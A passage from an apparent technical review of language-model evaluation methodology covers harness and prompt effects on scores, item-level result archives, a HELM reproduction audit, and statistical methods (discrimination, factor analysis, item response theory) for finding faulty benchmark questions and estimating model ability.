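LLaMA 65B leads in the first two columns, but Falcon 40B overtakes it in the third. No fixed correction would reconcile the scores, because the harness scores LLaMA 65B 14.9 points lower than HELM does and GPT-NeoX 7.7 points higher. If a researcher combines rows from HELM and the harness in one matrix, part of the difference between models will come from differences between the two programs.

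The harness's name isn't enough to identify the code behind a score, because that code changes. EleutherAI's contributors later rewrote the MMLU test to match the original. Another old version handled spaces in a way that disadvantaged LLaMA-based models. One user in *Score gap in arc challenge* says the leaderboard listed SuperPlatty-30B at 59.2 instead of 66.1. Hugging Face reran the affected models.

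Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a different method from the one in HELM Classic, the original project. The 2024 release uses the same prompts for every model except Claude, so Claude's rows come from a slightly different test than the other rows in that release.

### Prompts, answer extraction and providers

Prompt format alone can produce very large differences in scores. OPT, for example, scored 30% on HellaSwag with one format and 79% with another. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) tests the effect of smaller prompt changes on seven models, using science, arithmetic and general knowledge questions. Random changes lowered accuracy by 6.9% for GPT-5-nano and 35.7% for Google's small Gemma 2 2B. All seven models did worse, although for one the drop was not statistically significant. Because models react so differently, an unusual prompt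 can change their ranking as well as their scores.

Studying how prompt wording affects results is expensive because each version of a prompt needs a new run. Batzner and colleagues discuss the extreme cost of rerunning leaderboards for research, citing DOVE, a large dataset of model predictions that Habba and colleagues published in 2025.

After a model replies, the harness has to extract the answer from the text. In *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, the user MaziyarPanahi noted that the Open LLM Leaderboard gave this model 0.31 on a set of hard maths problems, while its item-level file showed a much lower score. The maintainers explained that they had fixed a fault in how they extracted answers and recalculated the averages, but had forgotten to update the item-level files, so the scores differed even though the model's replies were the same.

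A researcher who copied the scores from that file would have entered 0 for some problems the model had solved. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face later replaced the grading again and regraded all 3,751 models ever submitted, so a maths score from this leaderboard also needs a date.

The provider is the company or program that runs the model. Two providers can run the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) at different numerical precision, or prepare and trim the text differently. The effects of these choices are easy to mistake for differences between models, particularly when a record names only the model.

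### Every Eval Ever

Several projects now collect results in a shared format. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026. Batzner and colleagues divide its records into five blocks:

1. Source: who produced the result, whether they developed the model, and whether the score comes from a run or was copied from a publication.
2. Model: its name and how the evaluator accessed it.
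3. Configuration: settings such as temperature and maximum length.
4. Results: the scores, their range, and whether a higher number is better.
5. Item-level data: an optional second file with prompts, outputs, references and scores.

The item file has one line per answer and can hold single replies, conversations, or the full record of an agent using tools. An identifier links each line to the run it came from.

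The project has converters for the harnesses HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect (from the UK's AI Security Institute). The HELM converter requires four of the eight files in a run: run_spec, scenario, scenario_state and per_instance_stats. The Ecosyste.ms downloader fetches only one of these by default, so anyone using it with the converter has to get the other three separately.

Volunteers have added converters for many public leaderboards. Most of these copy only averages, because that is all the leaderboard publishes.

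The database lists 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 formats. Its results, about 230,000 in total, are averages, and 71% come from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers. A score copied from a paper normally comes without the individual answers, so most of the database probably can't supply any data for an item-level matrix. The model count is also probably too high, because variants such as "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" still have separate entries.

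Batzner and colleagues describe three examples of results with item-level data but don't give a total. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has 198 items and 69 models. JudgeBench has 350 items and 55 models, and Wordle Arena has 63 items and 46 models. If complete, the three item-by-model matrices have 35,810 cells in total, which is enough for the statistical models the project fitted to them but far fewer than in a single large HELM release.

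Averages are still useful for finding out who has tested what, and they would be expensive to replace. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results would cost about $4,000 to $370,000, depending on model prices. They assume 120,000 tokens per result, not counting any grading by another model. HELM's original runs averaged about 2.5 million tokens, so the real cost is probably far higher, as Batzner and colleagues expect.

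### Archives of individual answers

OpenEval organizes its records by item instead of by run. Each response is stored under its item, with the model that produced it and one or more scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, the paper that introduces OpenEval, reports more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, and uses some of the responses to look for faulty questions.

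OpenEval also stores the original question separately from the prompt sent to the model, so a researcher can join records from different harnesses on the question and still check the text that each harness sent. Some of OpenEval's data come from HELM, so a researcher who combines the two archives should remove duplicates.

The number of models per dataset in OpenEval ranges from 11 to 252. OpenEval contains roughly 15% of the about 71 million responses there would be if all 444 models had answered all 160,000 items.

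The largest of the three is the Measurement Data Bank (*measurement db*) from Stanford's AIMS Lab, which lists 270 benchmarks, 8.4 million items, 781 AI subjects (models or agents) and 92.1 million responses. It includes the ReEval matrix and several later HELM projects, and it often keeps a benchmark's original grading scale.

Two of the benchmarks, NaturalReasoning and PRM800K, account for 2.1 million items, a quarter of the total. Each has answers from only one subject, so its items can't be used to compare models. NaturalReasoning's answers are also ungraded.

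The number of subjects is also hard to interpret. One benchmark alone has 4,278, but the whole bank has 781, so the overall figure must group some variants together. Even with only 781 rows, a matrix of all 8.4 million items would have results in at most 1.4% of its cells. The bank works best for one benchmark at a time, or for a few that share many models.

A fourth collection comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and it is more uniform because one team ran the same tests on every model. The leaderboard's first version used six benchmarks and closed in June 2024, according to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds 7,059 datasets, most of which contain one model's detailed results.

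The second version also has a file for each model. The files that Hugging Face lists from early 2025 have about 43,200 rows each. Some rows may be copies of the same answer, so it's worth checking for duplicates before counting items.

| Archive | Averages | Individual answers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | About 230,000 | Optional, with no published total | 22,235 |
| OpenEval | Users can calculate them | More than 10.7 million | 444 |
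| Measurement Data Bank | Users can calculate them | 92.1 million | 781 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, second version | On the leaderboard | About 43,200 rows in a typical file | 3,751 |

### Rerunning HELM

Batzner and colleagues tested how well HELM's published records could be reproduced. They reran three open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks in which the model gives one reply to one prompt. They converted HELM's official records and their own to the shared format, matched the items by hash, and compared the scores.

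Their measure of agreement is the share of corresponding scores that are equal, ignoring tiny rounding differences. It doesn't compare the text, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. A benchmark with several main metrics contributes several scores per item.

Of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, 39 could be compared. The other three were all on Entity Matching, a task in which the model decides whether two product listings describe the same thing. The official and new records each had 1,000 items with the same IDs, but none of the hashes matched.

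HELM's code for this task builds a table of product pairs, takes a random sample, and numbers the items by position. Both runs used the same random seed, so the code picked the same positions. However, a newer version of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, put the rows in a different order, so those positions held different products. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running HELM with both versions of pandas. The old version reproduced the official sample, and the newer version reproduced the new sample. A researcher who joined the records by ID would have compared answers to 1,000 pairs of unrelated questions.

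The largest disagreement among the other 39 was for Pythia on a reasoning task made of short facts and rules. The prompts matched, but every official completion was empty and scored 0, while the new ones contained text and earned low scores above zero. HELM used the first line break as the stopping point for completions. In the official run, the completions began with a line break, so HELM cut off everything after it.

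The official run went through the company Together.ai, and the new run used Hugging Face's software on the researchers' own machines. The zeros are therefore very weak evidence about Pythia's reasoning, though a researcher could easily have concluded from them that the task was too hard.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, agreement was about 92% for all three models: 92.2% for Pythia, 92.0% for Vicuna and 92.7% for Falcon. Perfect agreement would have been surprising, because HELM runs this test at a temperature of 1, which makes the answers partly random. If a model has probability p of getting a score of 1 on an item, two independent runs agree with probability

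p² + (1 − p)²

The first term is the chance that both succeed and the second is the chance that both fail. Averaged over all items, this becomes

p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2 Var(p)

where p̄ is the average probability of success and Var(p) is its variance across items. Suppose one item has p = 0.9 and another has p = 0.1. The average is 0.5, which would give 50% agreement if both items were equally hard. The variance is 0.16 and adds 32 points, for a total of 82%. Runs agree more often when a test mixes easy and hard items, because the model usually passes the first kind and fails the second.

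Agreement can also be high when performance is poor. A model with a 4.2% chance of success on every item would get the same result on two attempts about 92% of the time, nearly always because both failed.

The formula fits the WikiFact comparison only roughly. HELM's settings specified five completions per item, but the official files contain one and the new files contain five. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 41% chance of at least one success in five, so a metric that counts an item as correct if any completion is correct will tend to give the new run a higher score.

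Several other combinations also did not fully agree. In the cases Batzner and colleagues checked, most answers matched, and the rest differed because the model's output had really changed, mainly for Pythia. They suspect the software that ran the models caused the changes, but can't rule out differences in numerical precision or the version of the weights.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says that overall the results "aligned nicely". That is fair for most of the benchmarks, but in the two worst cases the official averages looked ordinary, and only the item-level records showed that something had gone wrong. The audit covers three small, fairly old models on simple tasks. Tests of agents are likely to be harder to reproduce because they involve many more steps and more software.

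### The settings that are missing

Researchers can explain differences like these only if they know how each run was done. Batzner and colleagues measured how often the records in their database include particular details:

| Detail | Share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the dataset | 96% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Number of samples | 30% |
| Provider | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
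| Maximum length | 23% |
| Number of parameters | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

These figures give each of the 31 formats equal weight, which makes the records look more complete than a typical result is. About 98% of individual results don't identify the provider. The two measures differ because a few huge sources, such as the scores copied from papers, leave out most of the settings.

Reuel and colleagues found a similar problem in their own collection, which draws on the same database. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric they examined, 93.9% did not record a temperature setting. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had tested, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside evaluators.

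Scores from different organisations often disagree when they can be compared. Only 1.8% of the pairs in the collection had results from more than one party, but of the 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation, 94 had a gap above 5%. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since Reuel and colleagues use the same threshold for short and long tests, but nobody can tell which ones without the settings.

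Original logs, such as HELM's run_spec files, are usually a better source of settings than copied averages, but they can be incomplete. The provider field was empty for the official Pythia run, and Batzner and colleagues worked out that the provider was Together.ai from how that version of HELM chose one by default.

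## Using item statistics to find faulty questions and check what a test measures

A researcher with a response matrix can calculate how many models solved each item and whether those models also did well on the rest of the test. If weak models solve an item and strong ones fail it, the answer key may be wrong. Researchers also use factor analysis to look for groups of items that the same models tend to solve. These groups can help show whether a test measures the ability its designers intended.

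### Solve rate and discrimination

An item's solve rate is the share of tested models that answer it correctly. Specialists in educational testing call this the difficulty index, even though a higher value means an easier item.

Discrimination is the correlation between the models' scores on an item and their totals on all the other items. If s is a model's score on the item and t is its total on the others, then

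discrimination = Σ(s − s̄)(t − t̄) ÷ √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²]

where s̄ and t̄ are averages and each sum covers all the models. The result lies between −1 and 1. A high value means that the models that solve the item tend to do well elsewhere too.

In the invented matrix of four models and six items, the weakest model solved item 5 and the strongest did not:

| Model | Score on item 5 | Total on the other five items |
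|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 5 |

Two of the four models solve the item, so its solve rate is 0.5. The totals average 3.25, and the formula gives −2.5 ÷ √(1 × 8.75) = −0.85. These are the results for all six items:

| Item | Solve rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.85 |
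| 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Items 3 to 6 have the same solve rate, but only item 5 has negative discrimination. Item 1 has no discrimination value because every model solves it, which would make the formula divide by zero.

Leaving the item itself out of the total matters on a short test. If the totals included item 5, the correlation would be −0.69, because every item correlates perfectly with itself. On a test of a thousand items, the difference is tiny.

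### What a negative value can mean

Suppose item 5 has a wrong answer key, and A and D gave the correct answer. Correcting the key reverses all four scores on the item and changes its discrimination from −0.85 to 0.85. A and B, previously tied at four items right, now have five and three.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a GSM8K question in which a car bought for $20,000 loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The answer key subtracts 21% of the original price, $4,200, each year and arrives at $7,400. Taking 21% off the car's current value each year instead gives $20,000 × 0.79³, or about $9,861. If stronger models are more likely to do the second calculation, they are also more likely to be marked wrong.

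*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists three possible problems besides a wrong answer key: faulty grading, ambiguous wording, and items that test something other than the intended skill. Truong and colleagues found an odd case of ambiguity in AIR-Bench, a safety test. A prompt written in heavy slang asks for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, to see whether the model will produce a negative stereotype. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and got better scores.

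A sound question can also have negative discrimination if the test covers more than one ability. If items 1 to 4 in the matrix are about arithmetic and items 5 and 6 are about sports, the total that item 5 is compared with is mostly an arithmetic score. A sound sports question would then look faulty if the models that were best at arithmetic were worst at sports. Truong and colleagues show that this can't easily happen when models that are better at one ability tend to be better at the others, and more of any ability never makes a correct answer less likely.

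Chance can also produce negative discrimination values, especially with few models. There are six ways to choose which two of the four models solve item 5, and one of them gives −0.85, so an item that two models solved at random would get this value one time in six. With 66 models, the discrimination of an item unrelated to the rest of the test has a standard error of about 0.12, so chance could easily produce −0.1 but is unlikely to produce −0.5. The true uncertainty is larger when some of the models are closely related.

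### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applies both statistics to records from the OpenEval archive. It compares MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a later version with more answer options and expert review, designed to be harder and have fewer bad questions. The MMLU data cover 567 items and 66 models from before November 2023. The MMLU-Pro data cover 1,000 items and 72 models from after June 2024.

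| Solve rate | MMLU items | Mean discrimination | MMLU-Pro items | Mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 and above | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The table leaves out 22 MMLU-Pro items on which every model got the same score.

On 373 of the MMLU-Pro items, at least 80% of the models answered correctly, compared with only two of the MMLU items. Solve rates depend on the models as well as the items, and the two tests were given to different groups of models, so these counts don't show which test is easier. The newer models used for MMLU-Pro would probably have had much higher solve rates on MMLU than the older ones did. To compare the difficulty of the two tests, a researcher needs some models that have answered both. Many MMLU-Pro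 items were, however, already easy for models released after June 2024.

The paper also finds that MMLU-Pro has a smaller share of items with low discrimination. The table implies that average discrimination is about 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. Much of this gap comes from the benchmarks' different mixes of solve rates, since items that almost every model fails can't separate models well. If MMLU-Pro had the same mix as MMLU, its average would be about 0.33, and the gap would shrink to 0.10.

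MMLU-Pro is ahead in every row of the table, and the difference is statistically significant in three of them. However, a group of models with a wider range of ability produces higher correlations on any test, so the models could account for the rest of the gap. The paper acknowledges this possibility. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence for the designers' claim that MMLU-Pro is a cleaner test.

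The 144 items in the first row are a good place to look for faulty questions in MMLU. If models guessed among the four options, about a quarter of them would solve each item, but fewer than a fifth solved each of these, and on average the strong models did no better than the weak ones. Some of the items may be hard questions with a tempting wrong option, and others may have the wrong answer marked as correct.

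To examine single items, the paper sorts the models into six equal groups by their totals on the other items and plots each group's solve rate. For item 496, which has a discrimination of 0.84, the solve rate rises as the models get stronger. For items 55 and 374, some of the stronger groups do worse than weaker ones. Each group has only 11 models, so one model can change a group's solve rate by about nine percentage points.

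The paper tests the stability of its MMLU-Pro results by enlarging the pool to 122 models. It draws 1,000 random samples of 72 models and recalculates both statistics each time. On average, the new values correlate with the original ones at 0.99 for solve rate and 0.97 for discrimination. Removing the models of each of the 17 developers in turn changes the values even less. The correlation stays above 0.98 whether the models removed are OpenAI's 21 or the 27 from Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

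These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the samples share many models with the results they are compared to. The correlations also describe how the items rank, and any single item's value is less certain. The average standard error for discrimination is 0.07, so an item measured at 0.05 could easily have a true value below zero.

### Sending suspicious questions to experts

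Truong and colleagues used statistics like these to choose questions for people to check. They started from the common practice of reporting a model's average score. If the average contains everything the test can reveal about a model's ability, then the test measures a single ability, and no two items should be negatively correlated. An item that is negatively correlated with another is either faulty or evidence that this assumption about the average is false.

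They flag items with three statistics:

- The item-total correlation is the same as discrimination, except that the total includes the item.
- The average tetrachoric correlation compares an item with each of the others. It treats every right or wrong answer as the result of a hidden level of skill that did or didn't reach a threshold, and estimates how closely the hidden levels for two items are related.
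- The scalability coefficient measures how far an item's relationships with the other items exceed what chance would produce.

The sign of a tetrachoric correlation between two items depends on four counts: the number of models that solve both items (a), only the first (b), only the second (c), and neither (d). The correlation is positive when ad is greater than bc and negative when ad is less than bc. In the invented matrix, two models solve item 3 but not item 5, and the other two do the opposite, so ad is 0, bc is 4, and the correlation is negative.

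Truong and colleagues first tried the three statistics on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which another team had already identified as wrong or ambiguous. Using any one of the statistics turned up the faulty questions faster than two simpler methods did, but missed some. Flagging questions that looked suspicious on at least one of the three eventually caught more faults. Flagging only those that looked suspicious on all three meant that a higher share of the first questions checked were faulty.

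They then used HELM's records for nine tests to find the 50 questions in each test with the worst average tetrachoric correlation, and asked reviewers to check them. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the three medical tests, a native speaker reviewed the Thai exam, and one of AIR-Bench's original authors reviewed AIR-Bench. A psychologist who specialises in maths assessment reviewed the two maths tests. The team checked the remaining two, which are mostly factual, against public sources such as Wikipedia.

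The measure of success is precision, the share of checked questions that turned out to be faulty. It reached 84% (42 out of 50) on the best of the nine tests and was lower on the other eight. The reviewers checked questions in order of suspicion, which may have made them more inclined to find fault, and there was no matching sample of unflagged questions for comparison.

The results do include some plain errors. For one MMLU question, the answer marked correct is that a "parsimonious" statistical model includes too many variables, but the word means that it uses as few as possible. For another, it is that "availability" is the odd one out in a list of security properties, although availability is one of the three classic ones.

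Many other faults were in the grading. In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, and around 28 of those had grading problems. For one question whose answer was seven dollars, HELM accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The question and its answer key are fine, so the item only needs rescoring.

Grading problems are slow to find by hand because a reviewer has to read the models' answers as well as the question. Truong and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's o1 do a first review of the same 100 questions, and 98% of those it called invalid really were invalid. The test is easy for the best models, though, and an AI reviewer may be less reliable on questions it can't solve.

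A few faulty questions can change a ranking when most models score close to 100%. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before another team corrected the benchmark, and second from the top afterwards.

The method works better with more models, and with models from more developers. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Two of their own tests used fewer models, with 41 for AIR-Bench and 40 for the Thai exam. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* page has the response matrices for 180 models and 21,905 items, so other researchers can repeat the analysis with different statistics.

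### How well the simple statistics work

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared several ways of finding wrong answer keys. They used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four of which ask which of several responses is best. When they ranked items from lowest discrimination to highest, 98% of the first 100 had a wrong key, as did 88% of the first 200. These figures leave out questions with no clear best answer.

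Land and Bikel's own method uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the abilities of AI models and the properties of items together. Its precision was 98% for the first 100 items and 95% for the first 200. The simple correlation also had 98% precision for the first 100, so it is just as good for someone who only has time to check that many.

Their study also compared flagged items with the rest, which the expert reviews did not do. GPT-5.4, combining the opinions of several strong models, judged 81% of the 874 flagged items to be wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. But the method flags items on which strong models disagree with the answer key. If those models share a mistake, GPT-5.4 is likely to make it too and count a correct key as wrong, so the method's true precision may be lower than 81%.

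Hardy and colleagues tested their own statistic, along with many older ones, on HELM's records. They checked the results against a list of known faulty items, some of which Truong and colleagues had found with tetrachoric correlations. A test like this favours statistics similar to the ones that produced the list, because nobody was looking for the faults those statistics miss.

Methods based on correlation cannot detect faults in items that all models answer the same way. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, 8% of the total, because every model except the specialised ones that score responses gave the same answer. Most of these were easy questions that all the models got right. But if the shared answer differs from the key, the key may well be wrong, so items with a solve rate of zero are worth checking separately.

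Known errors in answer keys can also point to problems in how a model was developed. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, one of the specialised scoring models, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys that Land and Bikel detected, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have seen the faulty answers in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but the responses alone don't show which.

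Hardy and colleagues point out that these statistics rank items for review but don't show why an item's values are unusual. Deleting every item with negative discrimination would also remove sound questions about less common abilities, which would unintentionally narrow the test.

### Factor analysis

Discrimination compares each item with a single total. Factor analysis allows for several abilities at once, by describing the pattern of scores with a small number of hidden quantities called factors. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic equation, which for one model and one item is

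score = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + error

Each model has a value on each factor. Each item has a loading for each factor, which measures how strongly the item's score depends on that factor. Suppose an item has loadings of 0.8 on factor 1 and 0.1 on factor 2, and a model is one unit above average on factor 1 and one unit below on factor 2. The model's expected score on the item is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 units above average.

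The software works out the loadings from the scores alone, and different sets of loadings can fit the scores equally well. For example, if a factor for arithmetic and a factor for vocabulary fit the data, then a factor for overall strength and another for the difference between arithmetic and vocabulary fit just as well. Researchers choose one set by "rotating" the factors, usually so that each item has a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the others. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it doesn't improve the fit.

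Researchers use factor analysis to study construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. According to Kearns, scores on two maths tests should agree with each other, and they should agree more closely than either does with scores on a history test. If every test agrees equally with every other, there is no evidence for a separate mathematical ability.

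### A deduction test that sorts by animal

The clearest result from item-level factor analysis concerns bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. Its Task 15 is meant to test basic deduction. One item includes the facts that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, along with some irrelevant facts, and the model has to work out what Emily is afraid of. The correct answer is "mouse".

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reduces the responses to about 1,000 of these items to three factors, then sorts the items into three clusters with similar loadings. Each column counts the items with one correct answer:

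| Cluster | Wolf | Cat | Mouse | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 221 | 225 | 0 |
| Second | 326 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

All but nine items are in the main cluster for their answer. The models apparently differ in which animals they tend to name, perhaps because some rely on the common idea that wolves are frightening. A model that always answered "wolf" would get about a third of the items right without deducing anything, and its average score could be mistaken for a modest ability to reason.

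This is strong evidence that the test partly measures something other than deduction. It doesn't rule out that some of the models can deduce, because factor analysis describes how models differ. A model that worked out every answer would do equally well in all three clusters and have little effect on them. An evaluator could check a particular model by reporting its accuracy separately for each correct answer.

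### Naming the factors in MMLU-Pro

The bAbI clusters are easy to interpret because each item's correct answer is on record. For MMLU-Pro, the same paper had to interpret the factors from the wording of the questions. It kept four factors, gave GPT-5 the 100 items with the largest loadings on each, and asked for a description, which people then revised:

1. formal, quantitative, multi-step modelling
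2. domain-specific recall and simple reasoning
3. conceptual understanding and explanation
4. applied synthesis and case-based judgment.

Questions on the same subject, such as physics or psychology, could belong to different factors. The paper takes this as evidence that the benchmark tests reasoning more heavily than MMLU did, as its designers intended.

To check the labels, the paper compares each model's average on the 100 items for a factor with its scores on two other tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and Omni-MATH (olympiad maths). The results broadly matched the expectation that factor 1 would correlate with both tests and factor 4 mainly with GPQA. Factors 2 and 3 had weaker correlations with both. The check best supports the label for factor 1, since a factor with so many calculation items should predict scores in maths and science.

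The other labels are much less certain. The example item for "conceptual understanding" is a question about what the term "hypothesis testing" means, which could just as well test recall. The paper's analysis of the original MMLU has a factor with the same label, and its example is a vocabulary question about the name of the hidden part of the Deep Web. The paper also chose the items to average by the size of their loadings, ignoring the sign, so if some loadings were negative, an average would mix items that models strong on that factor solve with items they fail. The paper treats the labels as exploratory.

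### Factors from HELM's task scores

Factor analysis can be done without item-level records. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used HELM's average scores for 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variation in the scores.

Burnell and colleagues had labelled bAbI, one of the 27 tasks, as deductive reasoning before the analysis, but it loaded only moderately on the reasoning factor. They suggested that the factor might mainly represent inductive reasoning, which means drawing general conclusions from examples. The item-level results suggest another explanation, which is that bAbI scores partly reflect the models' preferences for certain answers. Researchers could not have detected these preferences from one average per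 model.

The "language modelling" factor may also reflect the scoring method, either instead of a real ability or alongside one. Three of its four main tasks are scored in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, while most of the other tasks are scored on right answers.

The reasoning factor depends heavily on two models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 score 3.58 and 3.11 on it, the next model scores 1.04, and the other 26 score between −0.60 and 0.61. Those two closely related models account for about 78% of the variation in the factor, so it could equally represent whatever OpenAI did differently in training them. The two tasks with the highest loadings are a test of social bias and a test of common misconceptions, ahead of any maths task. Burnell and colleagues explain that these tasks also require reasoning, which is plausible, but they thought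 of this explanation after seeing the loadings.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small. Their main analysis fits the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common fit index for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. They repeated it with a Bayesian method, which copes better with small samples, and got similar factors, so the factors are less likely to be a product of one technique. The second analysis doesn't correct for the lack of variety in the models, 21 of which came from three companies.

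### From a factor to an ability

Later studies disagree about how many factors there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten benchmarks and finds one general factor, which explains 75% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component explains 90%, though the study covers only 19 models and five benchmarks. The number of factors depends on which tests and models are analysed, so these results don't directly contradict the three factors from HELM. Benchmarks that all reward similar skills will tend to produce one factor.

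Kearns analyzed a much larger sample of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflected model size, since bigger models do better at nearly everything.

The evidence for that is mixed. Size explained slightly less than half of the differences between models on the factor. Kearns converted the scores to a scale that allows for guessing and has no upper limit. This change alone replaced the dominant factor with two large ones, at 41% and 37%, and adding size to the analysis hardly changed them. The score scale seems to have mattered more than size, which is a further reason not to treat a factor as an ability without other evidence.

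Naming factors is still a problem with more models. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses 5,055 models on 858 items from six benchmarks, so chance is much less of a concern. Its factors largely match the benchmarks the items came from. The factor dominated by TruthfulQA is called "misconception resistance" because that is what TruthfulQA is meant to test. But items from one benchmark also share a format, a writing style and a way of choosing wrong answers, any of which could make the same models succeed on them.

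Researchers can guard against this by deciding on the abilities first. Kearns describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that assigned benchmark tasks to categories from a theory of human intelligence before fitting the factors. The categories didn't fit the data acceptably, and the researchers ended up with a general factor and a smaller one that mixed reading and writing with subject knowledge. *AI Cartography* (2026) also specifies its structures in advance and compares them, including one with a separate ability for each benchmark and one with a single ability for all. A label added afterwards hasn't been tested in this way. To test it properly, a researcher would have to write new items that need the supposed ability but differ in format and subject, and see whether the same models solve them.

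## Estimating model ability from fewer items

Researchers can estimate a new model's ability from a small part of a test if they already know how difficult each item is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates both from stored answers. Short tests built from these records work well for models similar to those already recorded, but for much stronger models, many of the methods for building them do worse than picking items at random.

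### The two-parameter model

The most common version of IRT for this purpose gives the probability P that a model answers an item correctly:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the item's discrimination, which controls how steeply P rises with ability.
- exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718.

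A model whose ability θ equals an item's difficulty b has a 50% chance of success. Suppose two items both have b = 0, but the first has a slope a of 1 and the second has a slope of 2. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on the first item and 88% on the second, while a model with θ = −1 has chances of 27% and 12%. The second item separates the two models better because the gap between them is 76 points, compared with 46 on the first. The value of a can be greater than 1 because it is a slope, not a correlation.

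The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so θ = 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the models they used. Abilities from separate analyses are therefore not directly comparable.

Software fits the formula by searching for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed answers most likely, ignoring blank cells. For a new model, it keeps the item values fixed and finds the ability that makes its answers most likely. A simpler version of the formula, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success to allow for guessing.

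IRT is most useful when models have answered different items. Suppose two models each solve half of their items, but the first received items with a difficulty of −1 and the second received items with a difficulty of 1. Their accuracies are equal, but their estimated abilities are −1 and 1. If they had answered the same items, the Rasch model would rank them as accuracy does, because its estimate would depend only on the number of correct answers.

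### Item information and adaptive tests

The information in an item measures how much its answer narrows down a model's ability:

information = a²P(1 − P)

These are the values for five items when θ = 1:

| Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | P | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0.998 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

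The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, which happens when the item's difficulty matches the model's ability. An evaluator learns little from an answer that was almost certain in advance, even if the item has high discrimination.

The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 ÷ √(total information). A standard error of 0.2 requires total information of 25, which takes 25 items like the third in the table, 100 like the fifth, or about 2,500 like the first.

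An adaptive test uses this to choose items while the test is running. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the procedure as a loop:

1. Pick the unused item with the most information at the model's current estimated ability.
2. Give the item to the model and score the answer.
3. Update the estimate and return to step 1.

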